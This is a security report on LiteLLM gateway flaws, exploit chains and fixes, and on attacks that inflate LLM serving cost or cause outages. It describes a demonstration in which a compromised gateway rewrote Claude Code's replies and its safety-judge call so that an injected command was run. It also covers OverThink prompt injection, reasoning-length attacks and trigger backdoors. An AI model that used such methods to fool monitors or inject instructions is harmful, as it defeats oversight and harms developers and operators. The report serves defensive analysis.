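A management request, such as creating a key or changing a user's role, needs only the first five steps. LiteLLM serves its management and chat endpoints on the same port, so a mistake in the route check can open the management endpoints to any caller.

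Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes the gateway's roles. Organizations contain teams, which contain users. An ordinary user, or `internal_user`, can call models and manage their own virtual keys. An `org_admin` manages one organization, and a `proxy_admin` controls the whole gateway. The master key ranks above all three roles.

| Step | Record | What failed | Fixed in LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
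| Read the credential | CVE-2026-59822 | A meaningless token opened a session with connected tools | 1.84.0 |
| Look it up | CVE-2026-42208 | The caller's key could alter a database query | 1.83.7 |
| Look it up | CVE-2026-35030 | Two people's login tokens could share a cache entry | 1.83.0 |
| Find the role | CVE-2026-47102 | Users could edit their own role | 1.83.10 |
| Check the route | CVE-2026-48710 in Starlette, CVE-2026-49468 in LiteLLM | LiteLLM checked one route and ran another | 1.84.0 |
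| Check the route | CVE-2026-47101 | A field meant to restrict a key could widen its access | 1.83.14 |
| Check the action | CVE-2026-35029 | Any user could change the gateway's configuration | 1.83.0 |
| Check the action | CVE-2026-42271 | Any user could start programs on the server | 1.83.7 |
| Check the action | CVE-2026-40217 | Custom code could escape its sandbox | 1.83.10 |
| Pick a key and forward | CVE-2026-59823 | A caller could redirect a request that carried a provider key | 1.83.9 |
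| Pick a key and forward | CVE-2026-84377 | Checks on the destination missed nested fields | 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 |

Operators now need a newer version than any of these. In December 2026, OffSeq reported that a caller without credentials could read files on the server (CVE-2026-145672). The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Versions 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5 fix it.

### Why most of the evidence concerns LiteLLM

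Researchers can easily study LiteLLM because it is open source, and its popularity gives them good reason to. Shriki (2026) reports in *Off Guard* that Wiz finds it in about a third of cloud environments. The organizers of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with cash prizes, made it a target. BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started a bug bounty. The security company Trail of Bits later examined the code in a program run with OpenAI.

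Tech Jacks Solutions' *LiteLLM Security* counted 16 CVEs for LiteLLM by June 2026, and researchers have added more since. The count depends on both how many flaws there were and how closely people have looked for them.

According to LiteLLM's security notices, its bug bounty pays for supply-chain compromises and for access without a login. Many of the flaws in the table required an ordinary user's key, so they would fall outside both categories.

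### Mistakes in recognizing the caller

In SQL injection, a program pastes outside text into a database query, and the text changes what the query does. LiteLLM had this flaw in the code that checks virtual keys (CVE-2026-42208). An attacker didn't need a valid key, because the query ran before LiteLLM accepted or rejected the key. The database holds the gateway's user records and stored credentials.

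The security company Miggo traced the flaw to an error-handling branch that LiteLLM used only for keys without the standard prefix, so tests with well-formed keys would never have reached it. The standard fix is a parameterized query, which sends the outside text to the database as a separate value that cannot become part of the command.

A lookup can also return the wrong person's identity. LiteLLM has an option, off by default, that lets an organization's staff sign in with JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed login tokens from a central identity service. LiteLLM cached each user's identity using the first 20 characters of their token as the key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-390* (2026) explains that those characters are identical in all tokens made with the same signing algorithm, because a JWT begins by describing how it is signed. A caller could therefore receive the identity of someone who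 had signed in earlier. A hash of the whole token would have been a safe key.

STAR Labs' *Race Against The Patch* describes a flaw in an optional setting that keeps LiteLLM working while its database is down. In version 1.82.3, this setting gave callers an administrator's identity during an outage, whatever key they presented. Attackers could cause an outage by sending many invented keys, each occupying one of the ten database connections available by default. An operator may reasonably want chat to continue during an outage, but that doesn't require giving unknown callers control of the gateway.

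CVE-2026-59822 came from a similar fallback. LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools, such as databases and file stores, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Users present either a LiteLLM key or an OAuth token from an outside service such as GitHub. LiteLLM is supposed to pass the OAuth token to that service to check. But it treated every token that failed its own check as a possible OAuth token, created an empty user record and continued, so any string could open a session.

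The damage depended on the connected tools. Operators can make a tool server available to every key, and Shriki notes that LiteLLM's documentation suggests this for internal knowledge bases and calendars. The empty user could reach those servers too, so the flaw opened them to anyone who could reach the gateway. That included internal knowledge bases that an operator might consider low-risk when only employees can read them.

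According to the security company Corgea, LiteLLM now allows the fallback only if the operator has configured the target server for OAuth. If a request names several servers, all must use OAuth. LiteLLM refuses the request if it cannot identify the target.

### A route that two components read differently

An HTTP request contains the route in its first line and the website's name in a separate `Host` header. Starlette, a Python web framework, joined the two to rebuild the full web address, then split it into parts again. It didn't check that the header contained a valid name, so a header containing a character with a special meaning in web addresses could change where the route appeared to begin (CVE-2026-48710).

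LiteLLM's authentication code used the rebuilt route, but the software that chose which endpoint to run used the original one. An attacker could make a protected management route look like a public one, and LiteLLM would run the endpoint without requiring a key.

LiteLLM's *Authentication Bypass via Host Header Injection* lists three conditions for exposure: the organization runs the proxy server, not just LiteLLM's Python library; the server's version is older than 1.84.0; and untrusted clients can reach the server. The attacker must also be able to deliver a `Host` header of their choosing to it.

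A reverse proxy in front of LiteLLM may block such headers, but LiteLLM warns that some proxies forward them unchanged. GitLab's conclusion that most deployments are not affected is therefore too reassuring for an operator who hasn't checked. Version 1.84.0 takes the route directly from the original request. The developers then found and changed other code that used the rebuilt address, and released those changes in 1.84.3, 1.85.2 and 1.86.2.

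Many Python programs for serving models use Starlette through FastAPI, a framework built on it. SecWest's *BadHost* lists vLLM and Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference among the software affected by the flaw it describes. The security company X41 D-Sec found the flaw while auditing vLLM. vLLM's API key protects only certain routes, so this protection depends on reading the route correctly.

Starlette's advisory scored the flaw 6.5, while its discoverers call it critical. In Starlette itself, the flaw only produces incorrect text. It becomes a login bypass when another program uses that text to decide who may enter, so the library's score isn't a reliable measure of the risk to a gateway. Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* notes that Starlette 1.0.1 checks the header and ignores malformed values.

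### Management endpoints open to ordinary users

Even when LiteLLM recognized the caller and the route correctly, some handlers failed to ask whether the caller was an administrator.

The endpoint that changes LiteLLM's configuration accepted requests from any user with a valid key (CVE-2026-35029). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026) lists several ways to exploit this. A user could change the administrator's username and password, or register a new endpoint that ran the user's own Python code. A user could also read a private file by setting the web interface's logo path to that file and then requesting the logo. Version 1.83.0 requires the `proxy_admin` role to use the configuration endpoint.

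CVE-2026-42271 affected the LiteLLM endpoints that test a connection to an MCP tool server. LiteLLM starts some tool servers on the gateway's own machine by running a command. The test endpoints accepted that command from the caller, so anyone with a valid key could run programs on that machine. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists the affected versions as 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7.

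Testing a tool server in LiteLLM was as dangerous as installing it. The test saved nothing, but it had to start the program to find out whether it worked. LiteLLM now requires the `proxy_admin` role for both testing and installing.

### Sending a provider key to the wrong address

If a caller can redirect a LiteLLM model request to another address and the request still contains the provider key, the caller can collect the key.

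The security company Check Point describes CVE-2026-59823 as a server-side request forgery that could redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and expose provider keys, according to *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026). Anyone with an account on a vulnerable gateway could exploit it. Palmer gives 1.83.9 as the fixed version for both this flaw and the configuration flaw, but OSV lists 1.83.0 for the configuration flaw.

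LiteLLM's developers had faced the same problem in 2024. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026) describes how a caller could put a new provider address in an ordinary chat request, and LiteLLM would send its OpenAI key to that address. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that version 1.44.8 fixed this, but that most of the attempts it recorded used a nested variant the fix did not cover. The security company Escape likewise found that a check rejecting the address field at the top level of a request could be bypassed.

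The problem returned as CVE-2026-84377. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377*, LiteLLM's checks missed some sensitive settings altogether and others when they arrived in nested fields, the route or form data. LiteLLM then used an address supplied by the caller together with the operator's stored key. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377* confirms that any authenticated user could cause this.

Some users have their own account with a provider, so it is legitimate to let callers supply an address, but those who do should also have to supply a key. LiteLLM could bind each stored provider key to one address in the operator's configuration and refuse to send it anywhere else. That rule would hold however the caller formatted the request, whereas a search for forbidden fields works only if it covers every format.

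### How an ordinary user could take over the gateway

Obsidian Security combined three flaws to go from a default `internal_user` account to running code on the server, and rated the chain 9.9.

The chain began with `allowed_routes`, a list that restricts a virtual key to certain routes. An operator might limit the support application's key to chat requests so that a thief could not create more keys with it. LiteLLM checked each request against the list twice. The first check passed if either the owner's role or the key's list permitted the route. The second required the route to be on the list, unless the list was empty.

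If R is the set of routes that the role permits and A is the set on the key's list, a restriction should allow only the routes in both sets, R ∩ A. LiteLLM's two checks together allowed

(R ∪ A) ∩ A = A.

In LiteLLM, a key's list of allowed routes replaced the limits of the user's role instead of adding to them. Ordinary users could set this list because they create their own keys. When a user asked for a new key, LiteLLM checked that the key would belong to that user but saved the requested list without examining it. A user could therefore request a key that was valid for every route, including those reserved for administrators (CVE-2026-47101).

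With that key, the user could reach the endpoint for updating user accounts. Its handler checked that users without administrator rights changed only their own records, but not which fields they changed. An ordinary user could therefore change their own role to `proxy_admin` (CVE-2026-47102). An `org_admin` was already allowed to use this endpoint, so this flaw alone let them take control of the whole gateway.

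The new key also allowed direct code execution. LiteLLM lets administrators write Python checks, called guardrails, that inspect prompts and answers. It ran this code inside the gateway process in what was meant to be a sandbox. The developers gave the code a short list of permitted functions but didn't explicitly exclude Python's built-in functions, so Python added them automatically, including the ones that open files and load other modules (CVE-2026-40217).

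LiteLLM's endpoint for testing guardrail code searched the code for forbidden words before running it. X41 D-Sec showed that code could get past this search by changing its own compiled instructions while running. The endpoints that installed guardrails for production use didn't search the code.

At each point, the developers had relied on a check elsewhere. The route check accepted the list on a key as legitimate, although the code that created keys had never examined it. The guardrail handlers relied on the route check to admit only administrators. The account handler checked whose record a user was changing, but left it to the route check to keep ordinary users away from sensitive fields. When the route check failed, no later check stopped the user.

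BerriAI first added an administrator check to the guardrail endpoints, so from version 1.82.0 an attacker had to become an administrator before using them. Later versions blocked users from changing their own role and replaced the word search with RestrictedPython, a tool that limits what Python code can do. The key-list flaw took longest to fix because several endpoints could write the same field. Obsidian lists 1.83.14-stable as the first version with all the fixes.

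### What an attacker gains

An attacker who compromises a gateway can steal the provider keys, the database password and the credentials for connected tools. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the decryption key is on the same server. The attacker can also read the prompts and answers that pass through the gateway.

Changing the answers may do more harm. Obsidian demonstrated this with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands on a developer's computer. The researchers used a LiteLLM callback, which is code that LiteLLM runs on each request and response. When the developer typed a greeting, the callback replaced the model's reply with an instruction to run a command. Claude Code was in a mode where a second model call judges whether a command is safe, but that call also went through the gateway, and the callback altered it to make the command appear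 permitted. Claude Code then ran the command, which gave the attacker control of the developer's machine.

An attacker who controls the gateway can write the model's reply directly, without having to persuade the model to follow instructions hidden in a web page. Training the model to resist manipulation therefore does not help. A safety check has to reach the agent by a route the gateway cannot alter, or run on the developer's machine.

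### Four attack chains in four versions

STAR Labs prepared attacks on LiteLLM for Pwn2Own while BerriAI was releasing these fixes. The team built a complete exploit chain for each of four versions, rebuilding it whenever a fix broke a step. After the first version, the contest rules gave the attacker an ordinary user's key.

In version 1.83.7, LiteLLM checked one of the fields that control route access only when it appeared at the top level of a request to create a key. A user could put the same field inside `metadata`, which holds free-form information, and LiteLLM would save it unchecked. The route check later read the field from there. It also matched routes by prefix, so permission for `/user` included `/user/update`, which still had the role flaw.

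BerriAI had fixed the role flaw by LiteLLM version 1.83.10, so STAR Labs used invitations instead. A team's administrator could invite any member of that team, and LiteLLM didn't check whether the invited person was already a `proxy_admin`. A separate endpoint gave the invited person's key to anyone with the invitation link, without a login. A user could therefore create a team, add the gateway's administrator to it, invite them and use the link to get their key.

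LiteLLM 1.83.14 completed the fix for Obsidian's chain, but STAR Labs still stole the master key from that version without first becoming an administrator. LiteLLM lets operators enter the name of an environment variable in a setting instead of the secret itself, and looks up the secret when needed. Users could attach settings for an outside logging service to their own keys, so they could name the master key's variable as the logging password and have LiteLLM send the master key to a destination they chose.

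Two weeks earlier, BerriAI had blocked such references in chat requests, but not in settings that LiteLLM saved for later use. The contest build did not include BerriAI's next fix, which rejected the reference when a user tried to save it. STAR Labs could not compete because its LiteLLM entry was not registered.

Obsidian's upgrade advice was correct for the three flaws it reported, but any user could still have attacked a gateway left at version 1.83.14. STAR Labs' repeated success also suggests that LiteLLM's permission rules were spread over too many places for its developers to check them all. The team used Claude to search the code for individual flaws, which makes this sort of audit easier for attackers as well as defenders.

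### A missing or default master key

LiteLLM gives full control to any caller whose key matches the master key that the operator set. The gateway needs this key because it starts with no users, and someone must be able to create the first one.

Shriki found that LiteLLM treated every caller as a `proxy_admin` if the operator set no master key and no other form of login. This is convenient for a developer trying LiteLLM on a laptop, but on a public server, anyone who can reach the server gets control of the gateway. A default key copied from an example has the same effect, because attackers know it too. Wiz found one of these two problems on almost a tenth of the public gateways it tested.

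BerriAI has since changed how its gateway behaves when no master key is set, but no software update can make a widely known key secret. A gateway could refuse to start if the master key is missing, too short or on a list of known example keys. Operators should generate a long random key, use it only to set up named administrator accounts, and keep it out of applications.

Severity scores can also understate the risk to a gateway with a weak master key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) gives a flaw in LiteLLM's guardrails a score of 2.1, on the assumption that the attacker already has a privileged account. That assumption offers no protection on a gateway with a default master key, because everyone effectively has such an account.

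### Powers that administrators are meant to have

Some LiteLLM features can be used to run code on its server. For example, an administrator can register a tool server that LiteLLM starts as a local program, and can choose the program's arguments. The program must be on a list of common launchers, but the list includes Python and other interpreters, which can run code supplied in the arguments. A comment in LiteLLM's code describes this as an "accepted residual risk" because only a `proxy_admin` can use the feature.

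According to The Hacker News (2026), CVE-2026-42271 was a bug because ordinary users could start programs through the test endpoints, whereas an administrator who does the same is using LiteLLM as designed. Administrators keep this ability after the security fixes. Obsidian used it to take control of a server running version 1.88.0, well after the three flaws were fixed.

Administrators can also create pass-through endpoints, which forward requests to any address. Wiz showed that an administrator could use one to obtain the server's cloud credentials from the cloud metadata service. BerriAI doesn't consider this a vulnerability and hasn't changed the behavior.

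BerriAI's position is defensible if the same people administer the gateway and its server, but in many organizations different people do. A team leader may hold the `proxy_admin` role to add users and models, and the organization may not realize that the role also allows running commands on the server. Obsidian therefore recommends treating the role as equivalent to server access. It would be safer to split the role so that permission to manage users and models doesn't include permission to install code.

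### Comparable flaws in other gateways

Other gateways have had some of the same flaws. The open-source version of Portkey's gateway let callers set a request's destination in a header, which allowed server-side request forgery (CVE-2025-66405). The cause closely resembles that of LiteLLM's problem with provider addresses. Portkey fixed the flaw in version 1.14.0.

Envoy AI Gateway is built on Envoy, an older general-purpose proxy. Envoy 1.9.0 and earlier applied access rules before resolving `../` in a request's path, so a rule that blocked an administrative path could miss another spelling of it that the server behind Envoy would accept (CVE-2019-9901). As in the Starlette flaw, one component approved a path that another interpreted differently.

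Kong's AI gateway features run on Kong Gateway, which serves management requests on a separate port. The open-source edition has no login on that port by default and relies on the network to protect it. CVE-2020-11710 concerns a Docker setup that made the port reachable from other machines. Kong disputes the record because the fault was in an example configuration, not its software. Copying the example would have had much the same result as running LiteLLM without a master key.

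These few cases show that the mistakes are not unique to LiteLLM, but they can't show which gateway is safest. Two of them concern general-purpose software from before AI gateways were common. Hosted gateways, such as Cloudflare's, are even harder to compare. Outsiders can't read their code, and a provider can fix its service without publishing a CVE because customers have nothing to install.

### Repairing the decision

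Every handler should check the caller's permission for the action it performs, even if the route check has approved the request. LiteLLM's endpoint for creating users stopped ordinary users from creating administrators, but its endpoint for updating users had no such rule. Developers can avoid this gap by putting the rule in one shared function that all code must call to change a role. An automated test can also call every gateway route with an ordinary key and confirm that the management routes refuse it.

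Gateways should also deny by default. A new route should be closed until a developer states who may use it, and a failed login check should end the request. These rules would have prevented both the OAuth bypass and the administrator access during database outages. Gateways should likewise accept only defined fields in their defined positions, and reject or ignore the rest. Free-form containers such as `metadata` should never hold permissions.

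A strict gateway is less convenient because providers often add new request fields, which the gateway will reject until its developers add support for them. A reasonable compromise is to pass unknown model settings through to the provider while applying strict rules to addresses, credentials and all management functions.

A separate management listener, on a port that only administrators' machines can reach, would have blocked much of Obsidian's chain. An ordinary user could still have created a key with excessive permissions, but could not have used it to reach the role or guardrail endpoints. Operators can get similar protection today from the kind of reverse proxy that vLLM's developers recommend, set to forward only chat routes. Users who create their own keys then need a small separate service to do so. A separate listener would not have stopped the SQL injection or the redirected provider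 keys, because those attacks could arrive with ordinary model requests.

Guardrails and local tool servers should run outside the gateway process, in containers that hold no provider keys. A guardrail needs only the text it examines and can return a decision or an edited version. A sandbox inside a Python process is a weak substitute for a container. LiteLLM's developers removed the built-in functions from the test endpoint's sandbox, but STAR Labs recovered them through a helper function that the sandbox still offered. A malicious guardrail in its own container could still read prompts, so the container should have no network access unless the guardrail needs it.

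Logs need the same protection as the database. In March 2026, LiteLLM's developers found that some custom guardrails caused the gateway to record complete request headers, including API keys, in its spending logs and monitoring data. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have used the keys. The gateway should remove credentials from a request after identifying the caller and before passing the request to guardrails or logging code.

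Installing a fixed version does not remove what an attacker has already added. Obsidian advises operators who suspect a break-in to replace all stored credentials and review administrator accounts and guardrails. They should also inspect callbacks in the configuration file, because LiteLLM's administration page does not display them.

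## Load, scaling and cost

An access check determines whether a caller may send requests to a model, but it doesn't limit how much computation those requests use. An attacker can therefore make a service too slow for everyone else, or run up the operator's bill, without breaking any access rule.

### Why requests differ so much in cost

A request to translate "good morning" into French takes a few dozen tokens. A request to review a contract may start with tens of thousands of tokens, and the model may then write thousands more. The model generates its answer one token at a time, so a long answer occupies the GPUs for much longer than a prompt of the same length.

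Long requests also take up memory. For each token, every layer of the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in the KV cache. A layer has several key-value heads, which each store a fixed number of values known as the head dimension. The memory needed is therefore

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number.

For a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, the key-value cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB, per token. A conversation of 32,768 tokens needs 10 GiB.

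Suppose the GPUs have 40 GiB left for the cache after loading the weights. They can hold 128 conversations of 1,024 tokens each, but only four of 32,768 tokens. Each long conversation takes the place of 32 short ones for as long as it runs.

A full cache also slows requests already running, because the GPUs read all of those requests' stored keys and values at every decode step. If two GPUs can together read 4,000 gigabytes a second, reading a full 40 GiB cache adds about 11 milliseconds to every token for every user.

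### How a few long requests delay the rest

Continuous batching protects users from one another to some extent, because short requests don't have to wait for long ones to finish. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* measured this protection on a vLLM server. When attack requests designed to produce very long answers made up 50% to 75% of the load, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token, and the gap between tokens grew by about 7%.

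The protection fails when the cache runs out of space. Suppose 32 GiB of the 40 GiB cache is in use and the next request has a prompt of 32,768 tokens. It needs 10 GiB, so it has to wait. Twenty-five short requests behind it would all fit in the remaining 8 GiB, but a scheduler that admits requests strictly in order of arrival makes them wait too, a problem called head-of-line blocking.

The server can also interrupt requests that are already running. Each request's cache grows with every token it generates, and when no free blocks remain, vLLM evicts the most recently admitted request. It later has to recompute that request's cache or copy it back from the machine's main memory. An attacker who adds a few tokens at the right moment can therefore force the server to reprocess tens of thousands of another user's tokens.

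### Prompts that prolong the answer

Research on such attacks predates today's chatbots. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs that made translation models use more time and energy. Later attacks on language models tried to make the model repeat a phrase or to suppress the token that ends an answer. *Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that these methods are unreliable because one unexpected token can return a long answer to its normal course.

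One attack targets only the beginning of the answer, adding 20 tokens to the prompt to make a reasoning model start with a short phrase of self-doubt. The search for these tokens also favors those that keep the model's attention on that phrase and make its later choices less certain. On school mathematics problems, the average answer from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, or 31.5 times its original length. Two larger models were less affected, with answers 3.3 times as long for QwQ-32B and 7.8 times as long for gpt-oss-20b.

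An attacker needs a copy of the model to choose the tokens this way, which is easy to get if the model is openly downloadable. A version of the attack that works without access to the model's internals produced an increase of 18.5 times.

Miao and colleagues also ran the attack against a vLLM server, with attack requests making up 10% of the traffic. The average number of running requests rose from 2.2 to 17.4, but the wait for the first token rose only from 22 to 40 milliseconds, which few users would notice. This fits the earlier finding that long answers do little harm to others while the cache has room, as only 17% of it was in use in this test. The results are better evidence of wasted computation than of an outage, although Miao and colleagues report severe congestion when attack requests made up more of the traffic.

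The person who sends a request may be the victim of the attack. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) distinguishes a malicious user who slows a service down for others from an ordinary user whose system reads a document that an attacker has prepared. In the second case, the main damage is a higher bill.

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes a model use more reasoning tokens. The attacker hides puzzles in web pages and other material that an application retrieves, along with instructions that give the model a reason to solve them. In one example, a user asked in what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 reasoning tokens to answer, but 10,624 with a hidden puzzle. It still correctly answered that nobody has landed there, so the user would have had no reason to complain.

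Across three sets of questions, the attack increased reasoning by factors of 13, 46 and 12, and by a factor of up to 17 in programming agents. At the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens, the extra 10,240 tokens in the Mars example would cost about $2.76. Applications that charge a flat subscription would have to absorb this cost. Puzzles that look easier to people can take more reasoning tokens. The models used an average of 21,080 on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

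A model's publisher can cause the same damage through a backdoor in the model itself, rather than through text planted in a web page. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that make a model reason at length whenever a prompt contains a certain trigger.

### Attacks on the scheduler

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* also describes a more effective attack called Fill and Squeeze, which targets the shared cache. The attacker first sends requests that produce long answers until the cache is almost full, which causes head-of-line blocking. Smaller requests then hold the cache at its limit, so the server repeatedly evicts and restores requests. The attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the time between tokens in an ordinary streamed answer, because that time grows as the cache fills.

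The researchers tested the attack on vLLM 0.11.2 with default settings. These are the results with ordinary text prompts:

| Model | Average wait for first token, no attack | Under attack | Attack requests | Cost to attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 180 | $0.75 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 302 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 321 | $0.95 |

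An older attack that only tries to lengthen answers sent 4,613 requests to the Qwen model and had no effect on the wait.

The main results come from single GPUs, which have little spare memory. At the same attack strength, spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delay, and using eight prevented it. The attacker also needs a similar server to train the program that estimates cache use. Even so, an attack that costs less than a dollar is a serious risk for a small deployment. In simulations with real traffic patterns, the attack cost 40% less at busy times because other users had already filled part of the cache.

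An attacker may not need to fill the cache to stall a server. In the fuzzing study described earlier, a single client sending one request at a time stalled a vLLM server for everyone.

### A single request that exhausts memory

Some requests can stop a server before the model starts running. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that allows this, CVE-2026-116177, and links to the official advisory, GHSA-mm38-5g96-7j6x.

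Compressed images can take up far more memory once decoded. An image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels takes up 7.5 gigabytes at three bytes per pixel, but if it is all one color, the file can be smaller than 10 megabytes. The image library Pillow therefore limits the number of pixels it will open. According to Ferris, vLLM's image processor for Nemotron-VL models changed this limit for the whole program when it started, presumably raising or removing it. A caller without credentials could then bring down the service by sending an image that used up the server's main memory.

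The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x, and version 0.25.0 fixes it. Ferris's article of October 26 describes the fix as new that week, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-71486* (2026) already listed fixes in version 0.26.0 in August. Operators who have updated since then are probably protected. Those who can't update should require a login and restrict who may send images.

vLLM has had several similar flaws, including ones recorded by NixOS, a Linux distribution, and in Debian's *CVE-2026-55646*. In each case, the server did expensive work before checking the relevant limit, or never checked it:

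| Record | What the server did | Fixed in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GHSA-pq5c-rjhq-qp7p | Decoded every frame of a video sent as a series of JPEG images, despite a default limit of 32 frames | 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2026-55646 | Read a whole audio file into memory before comparing its size with the 25-megabyte limit | 0.24.0 |
| CVE-2026-116177 | Opened images without an effective limit on pixels | 0.25.0 |
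| CVE-2026-71486 | Converted tokens supplied by the caller into text before applying length limits | 0.26.0 |

A gateway or reverse proxy can reject oversized uploads before they reach the runtime, but a limit on file size won't catch a small file that expands when decoded. The runtime has to check the file's declared dimensions before decoding it and reject the file if they are too large.

Other flaws crash the server without using up its memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a combination of requests that makes vLLM choose a token outside the model's vocabulary. This crashes the worker and stops the service for all clients until the worker restarts. Ferris points out that a crash is more disruptive on a GPU server than on an ordinary web server, partly because a GPU server is expensive to restart.

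### What the autoscaler adds, and at what price

An autoscaler adds copies whether the load comes from customers or an attacker. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the basic rule:

desired copies = ceiling(current copies × measured load / target load).

"Ceiling" means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose a service has 4 copies with an average of 35 requests waiting at each, and the operator's target is 10. The rule gives 4 × 35 / 10 = 14 copies, so the 140 waiting requests would average 10 per copy.

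*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the cost of renting an NVIDIA A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour. At $3.50, a copy with two GPUs costs $7 an hour. Going from 4 copies to 14 raises the bill from $28 to $98 an hour, or $1,680 more a day.

A rule that compares numbers of requests can't distinguish ten translations from ten contract reviews. If an operator scales by the number of running requests, an attack like Chatter can increase the bill even when users barely notice a delay. Cache use and the number of waiting tokens are better measures of load, but an attacker can raise those too.

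### Cold starts and scaling to zero

New copies often arrive too late to help with a sudden surge because of the cold start, the delay before a new copy can answer requests. At 1 gigabyte a second, just reading the 810 gigabytes of weights in vLLM's example would take 13.5 minutes. Keeping the weights on a fast local disk shortens the delay.

Short bursts can be especially wasteful. *Horizontal Pod Autoscaler*, a set of unofficial notes on Kubernetes, gives 300 seconds as Kubernetes's default wait before removing copies when load falls. If a model takes ten minutes to start, an attacker could cause a brief surge, and Kubernetes could remove the new copies before they answered any requests. Running ten extra copies for those five minutes would cost about $6, and the attacker could repeat the surge all day.

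A longer waiting time makes the copies more likely to be useful but also makes each burst more expensive. Operators can instead keep one or two spare copies running and limit how many copies Kubernetes may add at once.

Some operators remove every copy when nobody is using the model. The basic scaling rule can't restart the service from zero, because it multiplies the current number of copies by a measure of load. A separate tool, such as the Kubernetes add-on KEDA, must detect the first request and start a copy. The person who sent that request waits for the whole cold start.

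Scaling to zero suits a model that people use a few times a day, but anyone who can start the service can also keep it running by sending an occasional tiny request. For a two-GPU copy, this would cost $168 a day. The gateway should therefore check the caller's key and budget before a request can trigger a start.

### An outage or an unlimited bill

Kubernetes lets operators set a maximum number of copies. With a maximum of 8, the service in the example can't cost more than $56 an hour, but an average of 17.5 requests would wait at each copy instead of 10. If the surge continued, the queues would keep growing and some users would give up. Without a maximum, the service might keep up with demand, but the bill would keep growing until the cloud provider ran out of GPUs to rent.

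Most operators should set a maximum number of copies and accept the risk of a partial outage. An attacker who pays little or nothing for each request can send more requests than any number of copies can handle, and a maximum limits the loss to a known amount. A company that loses more from an hour of downtime than from an hour of extra GPUs can set a high maximum, but it still needs one. It also needs an alert well below that maximum, so that someone can find out why demand is rising.

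If the gateway sends requests to a commercial provider, the provider adds hardware as needed and charges for each token. Capping the number of model-server copies doesn't limit that bill, so the operator has to rely on limits at the gateway and spending limits in the provider account. These also contain the damage when someone steals or resells a key.

### Limits on requests and limits on tokens

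Many web services limit how many requests each customer can send per minute, which works well when requests take about the same amount of computation. But if two customers each send 20 requests a minute, one with 500 tokens per request and the other with 30,000, the first uses 10,000 tokens a minute and the second uses 600,000. The limit treats them equally, even though the second customer uses 60 times as many tokens.

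A limit on tokens per minute tracks the work more closely. It should give more weight to output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens, and count reasoning tokens that the user never sees. Even a good token limit can fail against an attacker with many accounts, as Miao and colleagues showed in tests where the attacker had 20 accounts and five internet addresses. Attack requests again made up 10% of the traffic.

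| Defense | Average running requests | GPU cache in use |
|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| Attack, no defense | 17.4 | 17.3% |
| Limits of 20 requests and 10,000 tokens per user per minute | 16.4 | 16.3% |
| Maximum of 8,192 output tokens per request | 6.2 | 3.0% |
| Blocking the address after repeated long answers | 7.4 | 7.6% |
| The same, when the attacker changes addresses | 19.3 | 18.7% |
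| Detecting repetitive output | 9.1 | 9.2% |
| Using a second model to detect excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% |

The per-user limits had almost no effect because each account sent very little. The server received a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes, and about 100 of them were attack requests, five per account. An account that sends one long request every ten minutes rarely reaches a limit that resets every minute. The experiment shows that token limits need to cover longer periods, such as a day, and apply to whoever pays for the accounts. It doesn't show that they are useless against a single heavy user.

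### How simultaneous requests exceed a budget

A gateway that charges a virtual key only when a request finishes can let a caller spend far more than the budget allows.

Suppose an API key has $1 left in its budget and its owner sends 200 requests at once, each costing $0.50. The gateway checks the balance before admitting each request, and the balance is still $1 every time because requests are charged only when they finish. It admits all 200, which cost $100 in total. The possible overspending depends on how many requests can run at once and how much each can cost, so a smaller budget doesn't reduce it.

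The gateway can prevent this by reserving money before it forwards a request:

1. It counts the input tokens and takes the maximum answer length from the request or from its own settings.
2. It calculates the highest possible cost.
3. It checks the balance and subtracts that amount in a single database operation, so that two copies of the gateway can't both spend the same money.
4. It forwards the request, or refuses it if the balance is too low.
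5. When the answer is complete, it returns whatever the request didn't use.

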